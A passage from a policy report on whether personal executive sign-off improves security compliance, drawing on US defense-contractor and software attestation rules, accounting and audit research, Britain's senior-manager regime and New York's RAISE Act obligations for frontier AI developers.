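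The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits the outside assessors, thinks this would be a mistake. In its response to the department, The Cyber AB (2026) calls self-assessment a "failed methodology" and says the threat of a False Claims Act case hasn't made it work. It has an obvious interest in the matter, but it also admits that when it had to meet the standard itself, its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed.

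Its explanation is persuasive. The staff who assess a company's security are often the staff who run it, so every gap they report to their bosses looks like their own failure. Even an honest technician who has spent a year setting up MFA will tend to believe that it works. The same bias can arise at a bank in March, when the CISO asks the security team for the evidence behind the certification.

Outside assessors have problems too. In a 2025 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Pentagon had no process for verifying that The Cyber AB authorised only qualified assessment organisations. Contractors choose and pay their assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to be lenient. GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for dealing with a shortage of assessors. The Cyber AB counts more than 110 assessment organisations and about 2,000 contractors certified since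 early 2025. The Pentagon relies on roughly 200,000 companies, though many would never need an outside assessment.

The suspension accidentally tests what happens when an expected check disappears but the signed statement stays. The early results are mixed. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, which sells these assessments, 78% of contractors were continuing towards certification or already had it, and 22% had delayed or greatly slowed their efforts. About a fifth had stopped spending on certification. But for each security technology and activity in the survey, at least three-quarters reported no change in spending, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

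The survey does not yet show that the outside check was unnecessary. It took place within months of the announcement, and many contractors had already spent the money or expected the requirement to return. Large contractors can also demand certification from their suppliers whatever the Pentagon does, and only 23% of them said they were relaxing this demand. A government audit of contractors' scores in 2028 would be a much better test.

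### The form for software suppliers

The federal government also tried requiring signed security statements from its software suppliers. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and several federal agencies installed it. The agencies had little chance of spotting the problem, because buyers can't normally see how a supplier builds its software. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an order to set security standards for software that agencies buy, and in 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect signed statements from suppliers.

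The government published the standard form in March 2024. The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to state that the company followed certain practices, such as using MFA in the systems where it built software and checking the code for vulnerabilities. Suppliers could use an approved outside assessor instead. A supplier that couldn't truthfully sign had to list the practices it was missing and explain how it would manage the risk. Knowingly lying on the form could be a federal crime.

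For most suppliers, then, nobody routinely checked whether the signed form was accurate. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the government to start collecting evidence for the statements and verifying it, but President Trump removed that part of the order in June. The budget office withdrew the general requirement in January 2026, reportedly because it thought the process was burdensome, unproven and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies could still choose to use the form.

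"Unproven" is a fair description, but the form was in use for less than two years, and the government dropped the plan to verify it before anyone could learn whether verification would help. The withdrawal shows that officials thought the paperwork wasn't worth the cost, but not whether signing the form changed how anyone built software.

### Separating the signature from the check

The federal cases give good reason to distrust a security statement that nobody checks. Contractors broke promises in their contracts, at least one reported a very inaccurate score, and an organisation that accredits assessors failed to assess itself properly. Outside checks uncovered these problems, and in one case the contractor fixed its MFA immediately. The checks worked best when the results reached someone who could act on them.

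The cases are weaker evidence about whether a signature adds anything to a check. A specific statement helps prosecutors, who can compare the reported 104 with the assessed −142. Executives who know this may be more careful, but none of the evidence measures how much more careful they are or whether fewer intruders get in as a result.

A regulator willing to run an experiment could answer the question. All participating companies would have to install the same controls, report breaches under the same rules and file the same compliance report every April. A lottery would decide which companies must have their chief executive and CISO sign the report. At the others, the compliance department would file it unsigned. A second lottery would decide which companies learn in advance that an inspection is likely.

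| | No warning of an inspection | Warning that an inspection is likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsigned report** | Starting point for comparison | Shows the effect of expecting a check |
| **Signed report** | Shows the effect of the signature | Shows whether the two work better together |

Inspectors would later visit companies in all four groups, without knowing which group each belonged to. They would measure things that don't depend on what the company chooses to report, such as the share of accounts with MFA, the time taken to fix dangerous vulnerabilities and the number of former employees who can still log in.

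Serious breaches are too rare to use as the measure instead, even though the aim is to prevent them. Suppose that 3% of companies have one each year and the signature reduces this to 2.4%, which would be a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, DFS would need about 11,500 companies that sign and as many that don't, but it supervises only roughly 3,200 banks, lenders and insurers.

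Measuring the controls directly is far easier. If 70% of companies without a signature have MFA on every account, and the signature raises that to 80%, about 300 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Testing whether a signature has a larger effect when an inspection is likely would take about four times as many companies, or 2,400 in total, if the effect differs by ten percentage points. That is a large study for one state, but not an unreasonable one.

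DFS couldn't run the full experiment today, because Part 500 requires every covered entity to file a signed form. But it could run the part that tests inspections. DFS can already request the records behind a certification, so it could pick some companies at random, warn them in January that it will ask for their records in May, and compare their security with that of the other companies.

DFS's own files offer a simpler way to test whether the chief executive's signature matters. Before the two-signature rule first applied in April 2024, the chief executive could sign at one company and the head of compliance at another. The new security requirements and wording applied to all of these companies, but the chief executive's signature was new only where the head of compliance had signed before. If it has an effect, examination results should have improved more at those companies after 2024.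 Companies whose chief executives volunteered to sign may have been better run to begin with, so researchers would have to start the comparison several years before the change and check that the two groups were improving at the same rate until then.

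## Has personal sign-off changed behaviour in accounting, auditing and banking?

Personal sign-off has probably changed some behaviour in these fields, though not always as regulators wanted, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the other rules that came with it. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made American executives certify their companies' accounts, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but may have distorted their business decisions more. British audits seem to have improved once the partner in charge had to sign the report, but a similar rule in the Netherlands made no clear difference. Senior bankers in Britain say personal accountability has improved conduct, though regulators have penalised very few of them.

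### Four ways a signature could work

The most obvious way personal sign-off could change behaviour is through fear of punishment. Chief executives who could be fined, fired or (under Sarbanes-Oxley) imprisoned for years over a false statement have a reason to make sure that what they sign is true. The strength of that reason depends on both the penalty and the chance of getting caught.

Requiring a signature could also change behaviour by drawing executives' attention to what they are certifying, even if nobody ever punishes a false certification. A chief executive who otherwise never thinks about MFA has to think about it every April, and may ask why the project to install it is late.

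Personal sign-off could also prompt executives to demand proof from the people below them. A chief executive who doesn't want to vouch alone for thousands of logins can ask each department head to sign a statement about that department, and the heads can ask the same of their own managers. Accountants call this *sub-certification*. It may lead people at every level to check their work, or it may just create more paperwork, as the trade associations predicted when they objected to the second signature on the DFS form.

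Finally, signing might remind people of their own standards just when they are tempted to lie, an effect psychologists call *moral salience*. Unlike fear of punishment, it should work even on people who are sure they won't be caught.

Regulators need to know which of these mechanisms matters, because each calls for a different policy. If sign-off works mainly through fear, they should investigate more often. If it works mainly through attention, a short form without penalties might achieve nearly as much. The table shows what kind of test would isolate each mechanism and which of the cases below comes closest to it.

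| Mechanism | What a clean test would change | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | The penalty or the chance of detection, with the same form | Sarbanes-Oxley, and Britain's rules for senior bankers |
| Attention | Who has to sign, with no new liability | Audit partners' signatures |
| Proof passed down | Whether lower managers also sign | None |
| Moral salience | The wording or position of the signature | "Sign at the top" experiments |

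### The sworn statements of 2002

On 27 June 2002, two days after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of large American companies to swear that their accounts were right. For 688 companies, the deadline was 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) used the order as a natural experiment.

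If investors learn something new from a sworn statement, a company's share price should rise when its executives sign and fall when they miss the deadline. Researchers look for this in the *abnormal return*, which is the change in the share price minus the change expected from the market's movement that day. Bhattacharya and colleagues found no reaction whether executives signed or missed the deadline, and concluded that the certifications were of no value to investors.

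Chang and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, studied the same order and found that the companies that certified had positive abnormal returns on average. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found the same for 42 bank holding companies, which gained about 0.3 to 0.6 per cent on the day they certified, or $30 million to $60 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

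The gains were larger at banks that outsiders find hard to value, such as those whose credit ratings differed between agencies. This fits the idea that a sworn statement should be most useful where investors can check least for themselves. But most of the gain came from banks that certified before the deadline. Investors may have been rewarding the confidence these banks showed by choosing to certify early, and a compulsory signature on a fixed date can't show that confidence.

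The same problem affects comparisons from before signing was compulsory. Vermeer (2014), in *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?*, found that companies whose executives had volunteered a certification were less likely to manipulate their earnings upwards. An executive with honest accounts has little to lose by signing, so the signature may have identified companies that were already honest. It can't distinguish those companies from others once the law makes everyone sign.

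None of the share-price studies tests whether signing changed what executives did. The order mostly covered accounts that companies had already published, and the studies measured whether investors believed them. If investors had already guessed which companies would pass, share prices could have stayed flat even if executives had frantically checked their figures in July.

### Company accounts after Sarbanes-Oxley

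Congress made certification permanent that summer and set criminal penalties for knowingly false statements. Researchers studying whether accounts then became more honest mostly looked at *accruals*, which record income when a company earns it and costs when it incurs them, rather than when cash changes hands.

Accruals depend on estimates, which managers can manipulate. If a company sells $100 million of goods on credit and estimates that customers will default on 5 per cent, it records a $5 million cost. If it estimates 2 per cent instead, the cost falls to $2 million and reported profit rises by $3 million, though no cash has moved. An outsider can't easily tell whether the manager believed the lower estimate or chose it to earn a bonus.

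Researchers can't observe a manager's intentions, so they predict a company's normal accruals from factors such as its industry, sales growth and equipment, and call the rest *discretionary*. An honest company can have large discretionary accruals in an unusual year, so a high figure doesn't prove that a particular company manipulated its accounts. The measure is more useful for detecting changes across many companies.

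In *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, Lobo and Zhou (2006) found that companies reported lower discretionary accruals after the act and the SEC's certification rules took effect in 2002. They interpret this as more conservative reporting, which one would expect from executives who had become nervous about signing.

But conservative accounts aren't necessarily honest, as Zhou (2008) points out in *Financial reporting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. If the company in the example claims to expect defaults of 8 per cent, it reports $3 million too little profit this year. When customers default on only 5 per cent, it can add the $3 million to next year's profit, perhaps to help it meet a target. The first year's accounts look cautious, but the manager is manipulating profit in both years.

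*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2004; published in a journal in 2008) found that companies also got around the signature by changing how they manipulated earnings. Manipulation through accruals rose steadily from 1987 until the act passed in 2002, then fell significantly. Manipulation through real business decisions declined before the act and rose significantly after it.

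A company manipulates earnings through real decisions when it does something only to change the year's profit. The company above could keep its honest default estimate of 5 per cent and cancel a $3 million research project instead. It could also make more goods than it can sell, which spreads the factory's fixed costs over more units and lowers the recorded cost of each one sold.

The accounts are then correct, and the chief executive can truthfully certify them. The company may be worse off than if it had manipulated the estimate, because the research project it lost might have been worth far more than $3 million. An auditor can challenge an estimate of bad debts but has no reason to object to a cancelled project. If Cohen, Dey and Lys are right, the certification helped to shift misconduct from accounting estimates to business decisions that outsiders don't check.

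The effect of personal sign-off may fade. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* found that companies manipulated earnings less soon after the new rules, both through accruals and through real business decisions. In the long run, accrual manipulation returned to its old level, while manipulation through real decisions stayed lower. That contradicts the idea that companies switched from accruals to real decisions, but it hardly strengthens the case for sign-off, because accruals are the part of the accounts that executives certify most directly. Executives may have stopped worrying when few of them went to prison, or signing may have become routine, though the study doesn't test either explanation.

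According to both papers, accrual manipulation fell soon after 2002, but the signature may have contributed little to that fall. The act also created a new regulator for auditors, gave boards' audit committees more responsibility and made companies test their financial controls. Enron and WorldCom had just collapsed, so auditors and investors were already asking harder questions. Cohen, Dey and Lys also found that accrual manipulation had been unusually high just before the act, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

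### Auditors who sign and auditors who are named

An auditor's signature is a better test of whether signing makes people pay more attention, because the partner who leads an audit already answers to the audit firm and to regulators for doing it properly. For financial years starting on or after 6 April 2008, Britain has required that partner to sign the audit report in their own name on behalf of the firm. Previously, the firm's name was enough.

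Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the signature requirement. Abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, and auditors qualified their reports more often. To account for other changes at the time, the study also compared the British companies with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. The results were generally consistent with better audits.

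Audit fees also rose significantly. Partners may have worked more hours, which would suggest that signing made them pay closer attention. Or they may have charged more because they feared the added personal risk, which would not necessarily have made the audits better.

Financial analysts also seem to have noticed when Britain began requiring the audit engagement partner's signature. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment?*, found that the number of analysts following British companies then rose relative to the number following companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, which already required the signature.

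The main weakness of both studies is that the rule arrived during the worst financial crisis in decades, when sensible auditors would have become more careful anyway. Comparisons with other countries remove the crisis's effect only if it hit companies and auditors there in much the same way. It may not have, because Britain had an especially large banking sector.

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), considered requiring a signature but settled on a weaker rule that makes firms name the partner in a separate public filing called Form AP. Supporters hoped this would make partners more accountable and let investors judge their records, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024). Opponents replied that partners already faced strict internal controls and outside oversight.

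Companies that released their reports shortly before 31 January 2017 didn't need a Form AP, and those that reported later did. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) compared how audit quality changed in the two groups. If naming partners mattered, quality should have improved more where the partner's name became public. Virginia Tech's *Sarah Stein's Research Casts Doubt on Value of PCAOB Regulation* reports that the team could not detect a significant change due to the rule. Any immediate effects appeared only for particular measures, comparison groups or types of company, a pattern that chance also tends to produce when researchers run many tests.

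There are several possible reasons why the British and American results differ:

- British partners sign the audit report itself. American partners appear on a form that many readers of the accounts will never open.
- American partners may have had less room to improve, if the opponents were right about existing oversight.
- The American study covers the rule's first year. A partner whose client reported before 31 January still knew that the next audit would carry their name, and may have become more careful already, which would hide part of the effect.
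- The financial crisis may explain part of the British improvement.

Evidence from the Netherlands helps to choose between these explanations. Dutch partners had to sign, as British ones later did. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, by Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, compared Dutch audits before and after the change, using Britain as the comparison while it still had no such rule. It detected no substantial change in audit quality. So the difference between signing and being named can't be the whole explanation, and it seems less safe for other countries to expect the British result.

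### Signing at the top of the form

The best-known evidence about the act of signing came from psychology, and most of it has since been discredited. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in the journal *PNAS* that, in three experiments, people were more honest when they signed a pledge of honesty at the beginning of a form rather than at the end. They reasoned that a signature at the end comes too late because people have already lied and found an excuse for it.

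In the most impressive experiment, real customers of a car insurer had to report their odometer readings. Customers who drove more paid more, so a dishonest customer would report too few miles. According to Collins's *A default of disbelief*, customers who signed at the top of the form reported driving 2,427.8 more miles per car (10.25 per cent) than those who signed at the bottom. Moving a signature line costs almost nothing, and government agencies began to do it.

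The same five researchers and two others tested the result again in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). They found no effect in five new experiments with 4,559 people in total, or in a much larger repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments. When they went back to the insurance data, they noticed that the two groups of customers had differed by about 15,000 miles per car before anyone signed, which random assignment should have made almost impossible.

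In August 2021 the academics who write the blog Data Colada showed that someone had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data. The cars' annual mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000, with none above that, whereas most real drivers cover close to a typical distance and a few drive much further. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to Mazar (2023), one of its five authors. In 2023 the blog also reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments.

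The experiments mainly tested where people should sign, so they don't show whether signatures affect honesty. The large repeat of the laboratory study had no unsigned group, so it couldn't compare signing with not signing. Other laboratory studies have found that people cheat less after explicitly promising to be honest, so moral salience may still affect behaviour.

The experiments also did not concern liability. A participant who lied risked little beyond embarrassment, while an executive who knowingly signs a false statement commits a crime. Both sets of experiments tested whether people will report something they know, such as an odometer reading. But a chief executive who signs a security certification usually relies on what other people have said about thousands of accounts, and can be sincere and still wrong.

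### Britain's rules for senior bankers

Britain has gone further than most countries in making financial executives personally accountable. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. This led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, to insurers since December 2018 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. It is run by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave.

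The regime gives individuals duties instead of asking them to certify the firm's compliance each year. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how it works. A regulator must approve each of a firm's most senior managers, and each of them has a written statement of their responsibilities. The head of operations, for example, is responsible for the firm's internal operations and technology. Under the Duty of Responsibility, if the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

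The certification part of the regime covers the next layer of staff, whose work could do serious harm. Each year the firm must certify that they are "fit and proper" for their jobs. This certification covers people's character and competence, so it has little in common with the DFS filing beyond the yearly deadline.

For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA surveyed a balanced sample of 140 firms and their senior managers. Of the 117 managers who answered the main question, 94 per cent thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96 per cent of 119 firms. Some gave examples, such as more orderly handovers when a senior person left and clearer responsibilities for the board. These are signs of attention rather than fear, since people don't need the threat of prison to make such changes.

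The main problem with the survey is that the regulator was asking firms it supervises whether its own policy worked, and each firm's answer came from the person or team that ran the regime there. The PRA itself advises some caution for the first of these reasons. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, also objects that the survey covered less than 10 per cent of the roughly 1,500 firms concerned. Sample size is a lesser concern, because if about 120 representative firms answered honestly, the true figure would be within roughly four percentage points of the survey's result.

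It also cites independent evidence from the Banking Standards Board, an industry body that asked employees of its member firms each year whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. This is more convincing than the managers' own opinion because junior staff have less reason to flatter the regulator. However, the survey included more firms over time and had no comparison group.

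The PRA's harder figures, on discipline and bonuses, are less encouraging. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts. That is roughly one report a year for every 2,200 posts. Firms also cut bonuses over nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA couldn't confirm that the regime had any effect beyond that of its older pay rules.

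#### How many people have regulators punished?

By 2023 the FCA had started 64 investigations under the regime and only one had led to a penalty, according to IFA Magazine's *Just one senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. In that case, the FCA and the PRA fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who had written a whistleblower's letter.

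That count leaves out a case that the PRA brought alone and that is more relevant to security. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In April 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to supervise the supplier that ran the system, or obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

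The FCA's efforts then seemed to slow. It opened 12 investigations into senior managers in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in 2024, according to figures it released in response to a freedom of information request. HSF Kramer (2024) reports that since 2022 the FCA had taken action in two cases involving senior managers and closed 28 others without action.

More penalties followed in 2026:

| Person | Penalty | Reason |
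|---|---|---|
| Demetrios Hadjigeorgiou, SVS Securities | £56,400 and a ban from senior posts | Failed to manage the firm with due care while it put pensions into risky products |
| Howard Duckett, Beauforce | Ban | Lied under oath in court |
| Jeffrey Dawkins, Vector Wealth | £269,333 and a ban | Acted as a front man for a disqualified director |
| Kadi Kanizi, Vector Wealth | £20,000 and a ban | Failed to make sure investors received proper risk warnings |
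| Carlos Fuenmayor, BancTrust | £99,600, under appeal | Didn't tell the FCA about a foreign investigation and frozen accounts |

Three of the five cases are about honesty or openness, and British regulators could punish dishonest managers long before 2016. The FCA (2026) penalised Hadjigeorgiou under the older rules, for conduct in 2018 and 2019. The Duty of Responsibility was supposed to give regulators a new way to punish managers, but Mondaq's *The King's Speech* noted in May 2026 that they had never brought a case under it.

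The threat of penalties could be working even if few are imposed, because a perfectly effective threat would never have to be carried out. But executives also judge the threat by what happens to their colleagues. The PRA reported in 2020 that early nervousness about the regime had faded as people became familiar with it. If behaviour did improve and stay better, clear responsibilities were probably a bigger reason than fear.

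#### What Britain is now removing

The government has promised to halve the regime's burden on firms. The regulators consulted on limited changes in July 2025 and brought most of them into force on 24 April 2026. The changes gave firms more time to replace departing managers and reduced the number of roles needing certification by about 15 per cent, according to the FCA (2026).

The regulators proposed the larger changes on 22 October 2026. They want to abolish the yearly certification of staff and let firms notify them of some senior appointments that now need approval, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms' yearly costs of £434.5 million to fall by about 53 per cent. Ending certification would account for £133 million of the saving, or more than half.

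The regulators intend to publish final rules by 30 June 2027, but Parliament must change the law first, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026).

Senior managers will still have defined responsibilities and face the Duty of Responsibility, but firms will no longer have to fill in the same assessment every year for large numbers of people. Katten describes the aim as removing requirements where the evidence doesn't show that the benefits outweigh the costs. After ten years, the regulators evidently didn't have good enough evidence to defend yearly certification, though that doesn't prove it achieved nothing.

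### What carries over to security

False accounts are hard to sustain because they eventually have to match the company's cash. A company that reports $3 million it never earned must find the money or admit the mistake, and an outside auditor checks every year. But a company whose administrators have no MFA can go years without a break-in, and until one happens it looks the same as a company with good defences. Executives should therefore fear punishment less when they certify security than when they certify accounts, unless the regulator checks companies that haven't had a breach.

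Substitution would also be harder to detect in cybersecurity. Cohen, Dey and Lys could look for cancelled research because companies publish their research spending, but nobody publishes comparable figures for security. If a CISO moved three people from watching for intruders to finishing the asset inventory before April, the certification might become more accurate while the company became easier to break into. A worried signer could also stop ordering optional tests, since a bad result would have to go into the records behind the certification. Both responses would be rational because the certification covers only some parts of security.

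The findings about investors and analysts depend on the public seeing who signed. They hardly apply to DFS filings, because the public normally can't see who signed them.

Personal sign-off seems most likely to improve cybersecurity by making people pay closer attention. Someone who manipulates accounts nearly always knows it, but some of the gaps in the DFS cases were accidents, and even honest people can't fix a fault they haven't noticed. The British firms' examples of better handovers and clearer duties suggest that assigning a job to a named person can make people look for such faults.

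The search may find nothing if it stops too high in the organisation. A chief executive could collect twenty signed statements from staff and vendors without anyone having counted the accounts that lack MFA. Abarca's case shows the danger of relying on a supplier's word. It is harder for a department head to sign without looking if they have to attach the list of accounts and the date of the last check.

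## What must frontier AI developers already tell regulators about their security?

The largest frontier AI developers have to publish how they protect their model weights, but no executive has to certify each year that the company did what it published. California has required publication since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require it from 1 January 2027. Neither state's law requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights unless the theft leads to death or injury.

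Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version of New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced the whole article, so many descriptions written that winter no longer match the law.

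### The published framework

The final text, New York State Senate bill S8828, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the developer manages *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents in which the model plays certain roles, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

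The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Covering internal parties matters because an engineer with a legitimate login may be able to copy the weights more easily than a foreign hacker could.

The act doesn't define "unreleased". Customers can use a model through a website while its weights stay on the developer's servers, and on a natural reading those weights are still unreleased. But the act also requires developers to publish each model's "release date", so a developer could argue that the duty ends then. That reading would leave the most widely used models unprotected, and a court would probably reject it.

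Part 500 gives banks a list of controls, while the RAISE Act lets each developer choose its own. Suppose one developer promises that no employee can copy model weights without a second employee's approval, and another promises "appropriate access controls". If each company lets one engineer copy weights alone, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. The act requires a detailed description, which should discourage the vaguest promises, but a developer's lawyers still have a reason to prefer vague wording.

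A developer can also weaken a promise it has already made, but it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days of any material change, so outsiders can at least see what it dropped.

Regulators may not see much about security, because developers can redact whatever is necessary to protect their cybersecurity. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, where they can do so safely, and keep the full version for five years. The act doesn't require them to send that version to DFS, although the department may later require them to submit their frameworks.

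The framework is one of five things a large developer must provide. Three of the others go to DIGIT, the new DFS office that will administer the act.

| What the developer provides | Who receives it | What it covers about security |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework, reviewed yearly | The public | How the developer protects unreleased weights, with redactions |
| Transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model | The public | A summary of the steps taken to follow the framework for that model |
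| Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models, normally every three months | DIGIT, in confidence | Catastrophic risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight |
| Critical safety incident report, within 72 hours | DIGIT, in confidence | Four kinds of incident, including some thefts of weights |
| Disclosure statement, at least every two years | DIGIT | Nothing |

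Frontier developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less only have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report that needn't mention security.

### What happens if a developer lies

The act bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models. It also bans large developers from making such statements about following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

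Suppose a large developer announces that everyone with access to its model weights logs in with a hardware token, but forty people don't. The developer would have a good defence if it had checked the month before and a faulty tool had missed those forty accounts. If nobody had checked, the head of security might still have believed the announcement, but the developer would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable. This standard is more lenient than the one DFS applies to banks, under which an honest and careful signer could still file a false certification.

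The ban also applies only when a developer makes a statement. A cautious developer could publish its framework and then say nothing about whether it follows the framework, except in the transparency report for a new model, which must summarise what the developer did to follow it. A developer that releases no new model for a year therefore makes no such report that year, even if it holds a dangerous unreleased model.

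The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. False statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and failures to follow the framework all count as violations. Unlike Part 500, the act has no rule for counting violations, so forty accounts without tokens could be one violation or forty.

A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, whereas DFS's penalty against Order Express, the small money transmitter, was more than 3.3 per cent of that company's yearly revenue. The penalty section doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so the Attorney General would need some other law to penalise one that hid an incident.

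### Does anyone have to sign?

None of the act's ten sections requires an officer to certify anything. The disclosure statement comes closest, because the developer files it directly with DFS and can't legally operate a frontier model in New York without it. But Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists its required contents as the developer's names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. The first contact answers the state's questions but doesn't vouch for anything. If the developer files false information, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day until it corrects the statement.

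DFS opened the portal for these filings on 10 November 2026. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, says users must confirm they have authority to act for the developer. This confirmation identifies who is filing and doesn't address whether the model weights are safe. Neither the guide nor Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), in its account of DIGIT's official page, mentions a yearly certification. But they don't reproduce the forms, and someone may well have to sign the disclosure statement.

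The original version would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Those people wouldn't have had to sign a yearly statement. Under the amended act, developers only have to describe the "internal governance practices" that make sure they follow their own processes.

Registering with DFS doesn't make a developer subject to Part 500 either, because the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, not one of the financial laws that determine which companies Part 500 covers.

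#### Could DFS add a certification by rule?

Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the act. The office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The section's examples include incident follow-ups and copies of frameworks, but the list isn't exhaustive.

DFS could argue that a yearly statement of compliance is simply another report. DFS also controls the form of the disclosure statement and can require more information in it. It created the Part 500 certification itself, by regulation.

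A developer could reply that the act lets DIGIT ask for information, while a certification assigns personal responsibility. The original act assigned such responsibility in a mild form, but the legislature removed that provision. The developer's lawyers would certainly cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down a smoking ban that health officials had imposed by regulation after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on one.

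DFS could probably require an authorised person to sign a compliance report. The requirement couldn't be as strict as Part 500, because a regulation can't remove the act's defence for reasonable statements made in good faith. It is also unclear whether the Attorney General's penalties would apply to a document that only a regulation requires. The legislature could settle both points by amending the act. Hochul said in September that she would look for ways to build on the act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

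### The two offices that will enforce the act

Hochul proposed DIGIT, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, in January 2026 as a central authority on digital safety, with responsibilities well beyond frontier AI, National Law Review reported at the time. WRFA reports that its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, started in September as deputy director for the RAISE Act, alongside DFS staff who already worked on technology and cybersecurity. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that he had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a compliance software company, and that the state's budget for the act is $10.4 million. Large developers will pay the running costs through a yearly charge.

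DIGIT will receive the filings and incident reports, and from 2028 it must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it by independently evaluating AI systems and reviewing developers' frameworks. The state has announced $55 million in donations and capital for the centre, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

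DFS has much less power over AI developers than over banks. It can examine a bank and demand the records behind a certification, but the RAISE Act gives it no express right to inspect a developer or see its security records. DFS can fine developers only for missing or false disclosure statements and unpaid charges. The Attorney General has to go to court over anything more serious.

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and lend technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the same office, will lead it, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.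 Ten days after the announcement, the unit was still looking for lawyers, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

The unit will depend heavily on insiders, because most DFS cases against banks began with a breach that the company had to report, and AI developers have far fewer security incidents to report. James seems to have anticipated the problem. In September she asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. But the amended act dropped the ban on retaliation against employees who speak up, which Jones Walker had listed among the original act's protections. An engineer in New York would have to rely on the state's general labour law.

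### Stolen weights are usually not a reportable incident

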